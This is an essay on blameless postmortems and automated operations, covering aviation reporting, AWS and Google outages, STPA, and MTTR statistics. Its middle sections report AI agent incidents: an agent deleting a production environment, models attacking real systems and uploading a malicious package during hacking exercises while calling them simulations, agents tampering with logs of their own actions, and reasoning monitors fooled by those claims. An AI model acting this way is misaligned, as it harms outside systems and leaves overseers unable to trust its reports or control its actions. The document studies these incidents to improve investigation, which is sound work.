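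Every action item has an owner and an entry in the bug tracker. The Shakespeare team will fix the leak, add instructions for this kind of failure to its playbook, and rehearse that kind of failure in the next DiRT exercise. Senior engineers review the draft to check that the analysis is deep enough and that the plan follows from it. Google considers an unreviewed postmortem no better than one that was never written. It shares finished postmortems in a monthly newsletter and in reading clubs, and new engineers act out old incidents as training.

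### Why people hold back

The case against punishment is older than web operations. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descending toward Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

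The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting program the next year. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, took over collecting the reports and removing the names. The FAA waives the penalty for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation, unless it involved a crime or an accident. Pilots, controllers and others have since sent in well over a million reports.

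Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of eight hospital units suggests that fear can keep many mistakes from being reported. She expected better-led teams of nurses to make fewer medication errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. She attributed this to nurses on those units feeling safe enough to report mistakes. Eight units are too few to prove this, but the result is a good reason to be suspicious when an organization reports almost no errors.

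John Allspaw described Etsy's blameless postmortems in a 2012 post, *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture*. If a company punishes an engineer for an error, other engineers stop describing what they do. Managers then know less about how the work really happens, hidden faults stay hidden, and the next error becomes more likely. Etsy therefore asked engineers what they did and when, what they saw, expected and assumed, and how they understood the order of events. Only the engineer knows most of the answers, so the company depends on goodwill to get them.

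### The objection about accountability

Critics reply that a company that never punishes anyone protects careless people, and that customers who lost money deserve to see somebody answer for it. Allspaw responded that engineers do answer for their mistakes, by giving a full account and helping to prevent a repeat. The person who made the error often knows best how it happened.

The "just culture" in his title comes from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. Most organizations that use the term excuse honest mistakes but still punish recklessness. Dekker argues that the line between the two is much less clear than it looks, because the same shortcut seems sensible when it works and negligent when someone dies. He therefore cares most about who draws the line, and whether that person understands the work and has a stake in the result.

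The case for blamelessness is strongest for slips by front-line workers, who gain nothing from them and know things nobody else does. It is weaker for an executive who canceled a safety test to meet a deadline, because the decision is usually on paper and the executive may have profited from it. A company can handle suspected misconduct separately and keep the postmortem blameless, as long as it doesn't use the postmortem as evidence.

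### Whether postmortems change anything

In *The Site Reliability Workbook*, Google analyzed thousands of its own postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37% of the outages, configuration changes 31%, and hardware only 2%. The two kinds of change total 68%, close to the 70% that Treynor Sloss had estimated without giving data. The 68% may be somewhat too high, because rolling back a change is itself a reason to write a postmortem.

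The analysis shows that a company can use postmortems in a standard format to decide where to spend its effort, but not whether outages became rarer. Google has published no comparison of teams that write postmortems with teams that don't.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples of people who discussed their performance after a task, and found that these debriefs improved later performance by about 25% on average. But Kellogg and colleagues (2017) reviewed 302 investigations at one hospital system and found that the same kinds of accident kept happening. The most common remedy was more training, followed by changes to procedures and reminders of existing policy. Discussing a failure evidently helps the people who take part, but preventing others from repeating it seems to require changing the equipment or the system, which is harder to get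 approved than another training course.

### "User error" and "AI error"

In December 2025 an AI coding agent was involved in a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's agent Kiro make changes to a system, and that it chose to delete and recreate the environment. A senior employee told the newspaper of at least two recent outages involving AI tools and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

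Amazon answered that this was "user error, not AI error". An engineer's role had broader permissions than intended, and in Amazon's view any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the outage affected a single cost-reporting service in one region, and it denied that a second event had affected its cloud business. Amazon also introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

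Each side is partly right. The agent couldn't have deleted anything without the excess permissions, and Amazon's remedy is the kind of system change a good postmortem produces. But permissions explain only why the deletion was possible. A blameless analysis would also cover why deletion looked like a reasonable repair, what the agent knew about the people using the system, why nobody had to approve the step, and why recovery took 13 hours. It would include the engineer's account of what they expected Kiro to do.

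Amazon could test its claim that Kiro's involvement was incidental by giving Kiro the same task and permissions a few hundred times in a copy of the system, and asking engineers what they would do in the same position. If the agent deleted the environment in 5% of runs and almost no engineer proposed doing so, then those permissions were more dangerous for the agent to have than for an engineer.

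An incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) shows that an organization can acknowledge its part in causing a failure without excusing the AI. The institute was testing models' hacking skills when it discovered that one agent had submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert. According to The Record, the institute said that its "evaluation design choices" had enabled the incident "to some degree", but that the agent's behavior was more severe than it had anticipated. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), a follow-up by Anthropic, which developed the model used in most of the affected runs, notes that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time.

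### Finding incidents that nobody reported

An organization of agents can search its transcripts for near misses, while a human organization relies mainly on people to report them voluntarily. After the first discovery, UK AISI reviewed all 122 runs in the series with automated scans and human experts, and found 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 10 of the runs.

Anthropic has done this on a much larger scale. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. One of those runs contained a fourth incident, which happened in January but was discovered only in August. Anthropic then ran a first scan over 481 million transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million it flagged. This found the same four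 incidents and nothing else as severe.

A search like this can only find records that still exist. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that Anthropic's default at the time was to delete customers' inputs and outputs after 30 days, and that some customers could arrange for no storage at all. Under a 30-day rule, the January transcripts would have been gone by August. The paper recommends keeping complete logs for an initial period by default, and for longer when an agent handles money or other sensitive work. A significant drawback is that these logs contain private information.

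### Replaying the run

Engineers can test how one fact affected an agent's decision by cutting the transcript at a chosen step, editing the evidence, and having the same model continue from there many times. They can't rerun a colleague's decision this way.

Anthropic used this method on its July incidents, and doing so changed the company's conclusions. In each exercise, the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it available. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic at first attributed the attacks to the models having honestly believed this. It has since withdrawn that explanation and now thinks it relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

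In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed each tool result from that run separately to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79% of the results as likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified the system as likely real in about 1% of its steps.

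Anthropic then replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, regardless of the evidence added. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route. The mistaken belief therefore explains only part of the behavior, since strong hints had much less effect on the model's actions than on what it wrote.

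Replaying an agent's run can also show how much of the outcome was luck, which a human team can only guess at. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model identified the system it was attacking as real and stopped. When Anthropic resampled the run, the model continued the attack in most of the samples.

Interviewing the model was less informative. Its answers depended on the wording of the question, and some contradicted one another. When it admitted a chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. People in human postmortems also rationalize when challenged, but an investigator can ask a model the same question a hundred times without it remembering the earlier attempts, which isn't possible with a person.

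Replays also have weaknesses. Tools return different results later, and some actions are too dangerous to repeat, so Anthropic had another Claude model imitate the tools' responses in longer replays. The replayed model continued from a transcript in which it had already misbehaved, which may have encouraged it to misbehave again. Language models graded the results, and Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage. A replay also requires the same version of the model, which may no longer be available.

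### System, contextual and cognitive factors

Investigators need a possible explanation before they can test it with a replay. Ezell and colleagues adapted methods that aviation investigators use to trace an accident back from the last error to the conditions behind it. Their framework has three groups of causes, which the table applies to the Mythos 5 incident.

| Group | What it covers | The Mythos 5 incident | Records that help |
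|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and methods, standing instructions, and the software around the model | Anthropic looked for a cause in training and found no single one | Documentation and logs of every change to the model and software |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | Open internet access, a false statement that there was none, and no list of permitted targets | Prompts, tool versions and tool results |
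| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The model treated signs of the real internet as part of a simulation, and continued after acknowledging possible harm | Reasoning and actions, with the time of each |

"Cognitive" here describes a flaw visible in an agent's output. Ezell and colleagues don't assume that the agent has a human-like mind, and they warn that its written reasoning may not match the process that produced its action. They also acknowledge that the list of causes is incomplete.

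The main benefit of the framework is that it keeps an investigation from ending at the agent's last mistake. But it has no separate place for supervision, which the aviation scheme it cites treats as its own level. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a misbehaving run could continue. They made that decision under their own pressures, so an investigator would have to interview them and promise not to punish them, as Etsy promised its engineers.

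### Action items for agents that do not remember

An engineer learns by attending a postmortem, but an agent benefits from one, as from a drill, only if someone changes its instructions, tools, permissions, stored notes or training. However, one change reaches every copy of the agent at once, whereas each new employee has to learn the lesson separately.

One obvious remedy is to add a sentence to the agent's instructions, the equivalent of the hospitals' extra training. Anthropic tested this by replaying the Mythos 5 run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The reminder helped, but its effect faded quickly as the model kept working. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. It never stopped without a reminder.

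Suppose the postmortem concerns an online shop whose agents released a change that charged some customers twice. Having the payment software reject a second charge for the same order is a stronger action item than telling the reviewing agent to look for duplicate charges, because it protects customers even if every agent overlooks the fault. A daily comparison of orders with the bank's records would catch any duplicate charges that still get through.

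The engineers can test each remedy before closing the item by replaying the incident with and without the change. If the agents repeat the mistake in 30% of replays and the engineers hope to reduce this to 5%, the formula used earlier for the missing reviewer gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.0475) / 0.0625, or about 33 replays of each kind. A mistake that recurs in one replay in a thousand would require thousands of replays. As with drills, the replays should also vary the details.

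### Whether training penalties act like blame

Developers often correct a model in training by penalizing bad behavior. But Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), which found that penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the reasoning and still cheat. Similarly, the engineers Allspaw describes go quiet when their company punishes people for what they reveal.

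The resemblance is only an analogy. Engineers keep quiet to avoid a penalty. Training changes how likely a model's different outputs are, which can produce concealment without any fear or plan. The practical lesson is still similar, since a developer who penalizes what a model reveals may no longer be able to see it.

One of Anthropic's findings also has a parallel in the confidential reports that pilots send to NASA. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, but in 27% when the question included a promise that operators wouldn't read the answer. Anthropic considers the effect small. Investigators also can't routinely make such promises if they intend to read the answers.

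### The METR and Redwood investigation

The largest outside investigation of an agent incident so far shows how these methods work under pressure. In summer 2026, Wijk and colleagues, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, examined how OpenAI's agents had come to attack Hugging Face. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. To read it all, they used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free.

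The return visits mattered a great deal because at first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. A sample chosen this way makes the agents look preoccupied with intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. The investigators traced 100 random messages back to their senders and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Wijk and colleagues report that the investigators also discovered they had mistaken one agent's name for the name of a phase in the agents' project, an error that would have distorted the whole story.

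The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't recover the missing times in the time available, so the investigators had to estimate them. This is a serious gap in a postmortem, because the order of events determines who could have known what. Recording a timestamp for every action would have taken very little effort.

About 7% of the transcripts were also partly false, because agents had tampered with the record of their own actions. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. A person can lie in a postmortem too, but investigators can check that person's account against the computer's logs. Agents may have altered the log, so an independent program that they can't reach should keep it.

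Three people could not read that much text in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis that was hard to follow and often missed the main findings. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the attacking agents they were studying, which may have made the attackers' reasoning seem sounder and their teamwork more impressive than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

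Wijk and colleagues think that a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, though a human could not have done the work at that speed. Future investigators could have a model from a different developer read some of the same transcripts and look for disagreements. They could also test the reading agents on transcripts whose contents the investigators already know.

### Who should investigate

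The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a more ambitious kind of inquiry. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have outsiders lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Investigators would establish what the agents did and how their reasoning developed, look for the cause in training, and judge whether the company's remedies would address it. They would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. In the most thorough inquiries, developers would retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the behavior disappeared. An investigation could take weeks or months.

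The August investigation covered only part of this. Its seven agreed questions left out how training had produced the behavior, whether the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's remedies were adequate. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, so they couldn't replay its decisions. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they disclose. The investigators learned a lot about what the agents did but much less about why these models were inclined to do it.

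Anthropic has since agreed to give METR eight weeks, with a possible extension, to study its four incidents. METR will see transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees may share confidential information with it. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) also argued for giving policymakers reliable facts about what AI systems have done.

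In these arrangements, it is the companies that fear punishment. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Etsy made the same trade-off with its engineers, but a company has more control over what investigators see than an engineer does.

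In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board can compel airlines and manufacturers to provide evidence. The law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages, though an airline can still be sued on other evidence. An AI company that invites investigators in has no such duty to cooperate and no such protection, so a candid report depends on how much embarrassment the company is willing to accept.

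### Postmortems that AI writes

Google now uses agents to write the first draft of a postmortem for engineers. Malesevic and Heiser's *AI in SRE* describes how the agents follow an incident's chats, documents and video calls and summarize them. It says using agents this way improves quality and saves effort, but gives no figures for either.

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a related system that reconstructs the timeline by extracting each action, tool and theory from the responders' messages, notes and commands. A person doing this by hand usually misses things, but the software can capture only what people wrote or said. If an engineer briefly suspected the right cause and told nobody, the timeline will omit that suspicion, even though the engineer's silence may be the most useful thing to discuss. Engineers also learn by working out the story together,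 and they may do less of that if they are given a finished timeline.

Google uses the same records to evaluate its agents automatically. Every night it tests agents on recent real incidents. A language model grades how each agent reasoned, investigated and used its tools, compared with a record of a good human response. A simpler program accepts the agent's final answer only if every detail is right. An agent that proposes a rollback, for example, must name the correct program and version. Human experts verify the most trusted examples, and engineers supply more by accepting or correcting a suggested description of what they did to end an incident. A tired engineer could easily accept a wrong suggestion, which would then count as the correct answer for every agent tested on that incident.

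These tests are closer to a postmortem than to an ordinary accuracy score because they examine how an agent went wrong. They also share the weakness Anthropic discovered. Google requires its agents to log their reasoning and explain the options they rejected. These logs are valuable evidence but may be a poor guide to the real cause. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and the monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's repeated claims about a simulation. A reviewer should form a view from the actions and their effects alone before reading the agent's explanation.

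### Circulating accounts of failure among agents

Google also has a system, AI Insights, that reads past incidents, extracts what seems useful, and supplies it to agents investigating new ones. The agents would otherwise not remember the earlier incidents. Supplying these lessons makes good sense for technical faults, since an agent that learns that a certain error message once meant a full disk can check the disk first.

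Accounts of misconduct may be different, because a postmortem about cheating has to describe the cheat, and an agent that reads the description might copy it even if the postmortem condemns it. Wijk and colleagues similarly worried that transcripts full of agents conspiring might make conspiracy more salient to the agents they used to read them.

The attack on Hugging Face suggests that agents can pick up misconduct from one another, since most of those active on the message board at the time joined in. They were reading requests and results from agents already taking part. A postmortem could affect its readers very differently, because it would explain why the attack was wrong and how the organization had responded.

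An organization can run a small experiment to test whether its postmortems spread the behavior they describe. It gives one group of agents the full postmortem, a second group only the new rule, and a third group nothing, then assigns every group tasks on which cheating is possible and easy to detect. Until it has the results, the organization would be safer giving the full postmortem only to people and to the few agents that investigate incidents. The other agents need only the changed permissions and tools, and perhaps a short statement of what is allowed.

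## What automated operations have shown about staying reliable

Large online services handed most of their routine work to programs long before AI agents existed. Scripts carry out repeated tasks, controllers keep adjusting a system toward a target, and automatic failover moves traffic away from broken machines. Services of today's size couldn't run without these programs. But the programs also cause outages, and people then have to repair a system they rarely operate by hand.

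### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew on studies of industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable. But designers can automate only what they know how to specify, so the operators must handle the rest, including emergencies that nobody foresaw.

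Automation also takes away the practice that would prepare operators for those emergencies. An experienced operator corrects a process with a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again when it fails. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to take over quickly from a machine doesn't have that time.

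Monitoring the machine is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. The machine may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to check those decisions.

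Bainbridge suggested building machines that fail obviously and having operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or at least practice on simulators. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

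The paper is an argument supported by studies of industrial operators, and it doesn't measure how often automation does more harm than good. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends the idea to training, procedures and design, which can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on October 19, 2025, automated programs at Amazon Web Services (AWS) erased the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. The failure began in one region, Northern Virginia, but it took down Amazon's video and music streaming and disabled the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). The programs were conventional controllers, not AI agents like the one involved in the Kiro outage two months later.

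Computers find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that turns names into numeric addresses. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and changes them constantly as machines fail or join, which is too much work to do by hand. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the two kinds of program that make these changes. A Planner periodically writes a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three Enactors, each in a separate group of data centers, apply the plans independently, so losing one doesn't stop the updates.

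The outage began when two Enactors interfered with each other. The plan numbers below are invented to make the order easier to follow.

1. Enactor A picks up plan 100, checks once that it is newer than the plan in force, and starts updating DynamoDB's names one at a time. Unusual delays force it to retry several of them.
2. Meanwhile the Planner writes many newer plans. Enactor B picks up plan 110 and quickly applies it to every name.
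3. Enactor A finally reaches the region's main name and replaces plan 110 with plan 100. Its check at the start is now out of date.
4. Enactor B cleans up by deleting plans much older than its own, including plan 100. Every address under the main name disappears.
5. With the active plan gone, no Enactor can apply a new one, and people have to repair the record.

AWS had three Enactors for reliability, but this race could not have happened with a single Enactor applying one plan at a time. The numbered grants that would stop two agents from changing the same payment software would also have helped here, because the system would have compared the numbers at the moment of each change and refused plan 100. AWS doesn't explain why Enactor A was so slow.

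Engineers identified the DNS fault within 50 minutes and restored the records at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time. The disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., so about 12 of its 14.5 hours came after they fixed the original fault.

The next failure was in EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. A management program holds a temporary lease on each physical server and must check in with the server every few minutes to keep the lease. Those checks need DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since the outage began. Virtual machines that were already running kept running, but new ones could not start on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB recovered, the program tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

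For example, suppose a program handles 100 requests a minute, each request expires after ten minutes, and 10,000 are waiting in its queue. The first 1,000 succeed. The other 9,000 expire, and their senders submit them again at the back of the queue. If the program still processes the expired requests, it spends the next 90 minutes on them. By then the new copies have expired too, so the program stays fully busy without completing any more requests in time.

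AWS had no procedure for recovering from this. Its engineers tried several remedies, then at 4:14 a.m. began limiting new work and restarting the management machines, which cleared the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28. Bainbridge expected automation to leave people with this sort of task, which is rare, urgent and not covered by the instructions.

New virtual machines could now start, but a backlog delayed the network settings they needed. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines and drop any that fail a health check, began using some of them before those settings arrived. The checks alternated between failing and passing, although the equipment behind them was often healthy. The extra work slowed the checking system, and this triggered automatic failover, which removed still more usable capacity. Engineers stopped the connection errors at 9:36 a.m. by turning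 off the failover.

A smaller fault locked customers out of AWS's support site. The site moved to another region as planned. It was built to bypass a program that looks up account details if that program failed to respond, but the program returned invalid data, which caused the site to block legitimate customers. Zhou and colleagues found the same difference between missing and damaged messages in their groups of AI agents.

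AWS switched off its DynamoDB DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also promised to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove, much as Malhotra's colleagues limited deletions by agents. It promised to test the lease system's recovery as well as its normal operation.

### How automation spreads a fault

Two controllers can also conflict without touching the same record. In August 2016, Reddit's engineers were doing maintenance on a program that supplied data to the site's autoscaler, which adds and removes servers as traffic changes. They had switched the autoscaler off so that it wouldn't act on bad data. A second program, which kept every machine in its approved configuration, switched it back on, and the autoscaler took the site down (Nolan, 2020, *Constraints and Controls*). The engineers' intention was recorded only in a setting that the second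 program treated as an error. They needed a way to tell every controller to leave the autoscaler alone.

In two other outages in 2025, a change reached every machine at once because it arrived as data rather than as new software. Google had released new code, one region at a time, for the program that checks customers' requests to its cloud services, but nothing during that release caused the new code to run. On June 12, a policy entry with blank fields spread to every region within seconds, triggered the code and crashed the program. On November 18, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, doubled the size of a file used by its bot detection. Automation sent the file to every server, where it exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software that handles traffic. For a time the automation alternated between good and bad versions of the file,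 so the service kept recovering and failing again, and engineers first suspected an attack.

Companies can also release data gradually, but this takes longer, and speed is sometimes the reason for automating. A rule that blocks an attacker is of little use if it takes a day to reach most servers. An organization can still check the rule's format, try it on a few machines for a minute, and build the receiving program to keep the last good version when a new one makes no sense.

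Google's outage also lasted longer in its largest region because all the copies of the program there restarted at once and overloaded the database they read from. Engineers had disabled the faulty code everywhere within about 40 minutes, but full recovery in that region took up to two hours and 40 minutes. The usual protection is for each program to wait longer after every failed attempt, for example one second, then two, then four, with some randomness so that the copies don't all try again together. Retries also multiply when programs call one another in a chain. If three programs each try three times before giving up, one user's click can produce 27 requests to an already failing database at the end of the chain.

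Recovery is slower still when the repair tools depend on the system that has broken. AWS's engineers had to restore some of their internal tools, which were working by 1:15 a.m., before they could continue the repair. Redshift, Amazon's data analysis service, automatically replaces a machine if its credentials expire. With no new machines available, the replacements stalled and left some customers' databases unusable until 4:05 a.m. on October 21, more than 28 hours after the outage began. Redshift customers in every region also lost one way of logging in for about an hour and a half, because it relied on a service in Virginia. Google's simulated earthquake had exposed similar dependencies among people and their login systems. Engineers can test automation the same way, by removing a dependency and checking whether the repair tools still run.

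### STAMP and STPA

In these outages, almost every part did what its designers had asked. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built her accident model STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) for such cases. Nolan retells her example of a training exercise in which a fighter pilot aimed at another aircraft and selected a launch tube that held a dummy missile. An antenna was in front of that tube, so the plane's software chose a different one, and the pilot fired a live missile.

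STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. The older way to estimate risk combines the likelihood that each part of a system will fail, so it misses accidents in which every part works. Under STAMP, engineers decide which conditions must always hold, called constraints, and design controllers to enforce them. A controller can be a program, a person, a manager or a regulator. Each acts on a process model, its picture of the current state of what it controls, and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. An accident can occur because a constraint was missing, a command went wrong or the process model no longer matched reality.

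Nolan gives the simple example of an autoscaler that keeps at least three servers running, adds more when processor use exceeds 60%, and then waits two minutes before acting again. The settings define its goal, and the measurements show its current state. Nolan points out that a service level objective and its indicator form the same pair, and that people are part of the control system too. Weekly meetings about outages and an engineer's complaint about being woken every night are both feedback.

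Enactor A had a faulty process model. It acted as though plan 100 were the newest because it had checked once and never checked again. Similarly, the load balancers treated machines with missing network settings as broken. Perrow would probably call the outage a normal accident, but his theory is mainly a warning that systems like this will fail, while STAMP gives engineers specific commands and feedback to examine.

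System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method for doing this before an accident. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. Next, they draw the controllers, with the commands each sends and the feedback each receives. They then ask four standard questions about how each command could be unsafe. The table applies these questions to the Enactors. Finally, the engineers work out what could cause each unsafe command or prevent a safe one from taking effect.

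| How can the command be unsafe? | The DNS Enactors |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it when it is needed | No Enactor applies a new plan after the record goes empty |
| The controller gives it when it causes harm | Clean-up deletes a plan that is in use |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A delayed Enactor applies an old plan after a newer one |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | An Enactor stops halfway, leaving some names on an old plan |

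The first three happened in October. Such a table is much easier to fill in after reading AWS's account, so the exercise doesn't prove that AWS would have found the race condition. But the questions are fairly mechanical, and asking whether a plan could arrive late would have given someone a good reason to look at when the Enactor checked the plan's age.

Google's SREs have adopted STPA and a related method, CAST, for analyzing past accidents. An outage on December 14, 2020 shows why a heavily automated company would want them. Google was moving its login service to a new system for allotting computing capacity, and part of the old system wrongly reported that the service was using none. After a grace period, the automation cut the service's capacity to match, and people around the world couldn't sign in for about 45 minutes. The system had been in a hazardous state since the false reading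 began in October, but the error budget was untouched because users saw no errors during those weeks.

Treynor Sloss and Tim Falzone explained Google's use of STPA in a 2024 article, *The Evolution of SRE at Google*. They analyze a program that adjusts capacity limits and consider what it would do with wrong usage figures. The evidence for STPA in software still consists mainly of examples like this. A stronger test would have one group of engineers use STPA and another use their usual design review on the same systems, then count how many of the faults that later caused trouble each group had found. STPA also takes expert time, and a large service has thousands of commands, so a team has to choose which controllers to analyze. Those that can delete things or remove capacity are an obvious place to start.

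### What collections of incidents show

The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) collects public reports of software failures, from short status notices to full postmortems. For *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) searched more than 10,000 of these reports for terms such as "automation", "load balancer" and "retry storm", and kept 189 of the 459 matches for analysis. For each, Nash recorded whether automation had detected the incident, contributed to it, hindered the repair or been part of the solution, and whether people had to step in.

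People had to intervene to resolve 75% of the incidents. Automation often had more than one role in the same incident. At AWS, programs erased the record, hindered the recovery, and then completed it after engineers removed the obstacles. This fits Bainbridge's argument that people remain essential in highly automated systems.

But the 75% covers only publicly reported incidents, so it doesn't measure how often automation needs help in general. Nobody writes a public report when a program replaces a failed server in ten seconds. Suppose automation handles 1,000 faults a year without help and another ten become outages that people have to fix. Public reports would cover only the ten, so human intervention would appear necessary every time, though people were needed for about 1% of the faults. Companies also choose what to publish. AWS, for instance, commits to public summaries only for events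 with "broad and significant customer impact". The study is good evidence of how automation can be involved in serious incidents, but it can't show whether less automation would mean fewer of them.

### What the DORA surveys can and cannot show

DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research program that Google now runs, surveys software professionals about how their teams work and how well they perform. In its 2021 survey, teams that followed reliability practices most fully were 1.8 times as likely to report better business results. But in the 2022 survey, teams in the early stages of adoption saw little benefit or even a decline in reliability, and only teams that had gone further saw gains.

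The later result is plausible, since a team that has just started measuring its service will find failures it used to miss. But the same result would appear if the practices did nothing and only strong teams kept using them, and a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations. The same person usually reports both the practices and the results, so someone proud of their team may rate both highly. Skilled staff, money and good management could also lead to both the practices and good results. A large company could learn more by introducing a practice to its teams in random order and comparing the teams that have it with those still waiting.

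### Why average repair time misleads

A company that does run such a comparison needs a measure of reliability. The most popular is mean time to repair (MTTR), the average length of an incident, which is also one of DORA's four original measures of team performance. Nash explains in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* that MTTR comes from factories, where the same machines break in the same ways and take a predictable time to fix. Outages vary much more than factory repairs do. Most are short and a few are extremely long, so the average depends largely on how many long ones happen to fall in the period.

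Suppose a service has ten incidents in a year, nine lasting 20 minutes and one lasting ten hours. The average is 78 minutes. The team then buys a tool that shortens every incident by 10%. The next year has eight incidents of 18 minutes and two of nine hours. The average rises to 122 minutes, which makes the tool look harmful even though it shortened every incident.

In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulation at Google to test how often a comparison of average incident lengths correctly shows that incidents have become shorter. The simulation randomly divides a company's real incidents into two groups, shortens every incident in one group, and compares the averages, repeating this thousands of times. Nash's team later did the same with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022) reports that the average appeared to get longer about a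 third of the time, even though the simulation had shortened the incidents.

The average also varies by chance. lorin (2024), in *MTTR*, simulated 25 incidents a month from a single distribution with a true mean of 15 minutes. The monthly average began below five minutes, jumped to about 12 in the third month, drifted down over the next five and then rose sharply in the twelfth. A manager would have mistaken this random variation for real improvements and setbacks. The distribution has an especially long tail, and real incidents may be less extreme.

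A rough calculation shows how many incidents a fair comparison would need. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, considers a service whose median incident lasts 30 minutes, while one in a hundred lasts more than ten hours. With a common bell-shaped curve for the logarithms of the durations, the mean is 69 minutes and the standard deviation is about 2.06 times the mean. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction, each period needs about

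*n* = 7.84 × [2.06² + (0.9 × 2.06)²] / 0.1² ≈ 6,000 incidents.

A service with 50 incidents a year would need 120 years of data from before the change and another 120 from after it to detect the improvement. With one year of each, the average duration would look worse after the change about 40% of the time, despite the real improvement. Comparing the logarithms of the durations gives the longest incidents less influence, but would still take about 2,300 incidents in each period. Very large improvements are easier to detect, and halving the duration of every incident would show up with about 170.

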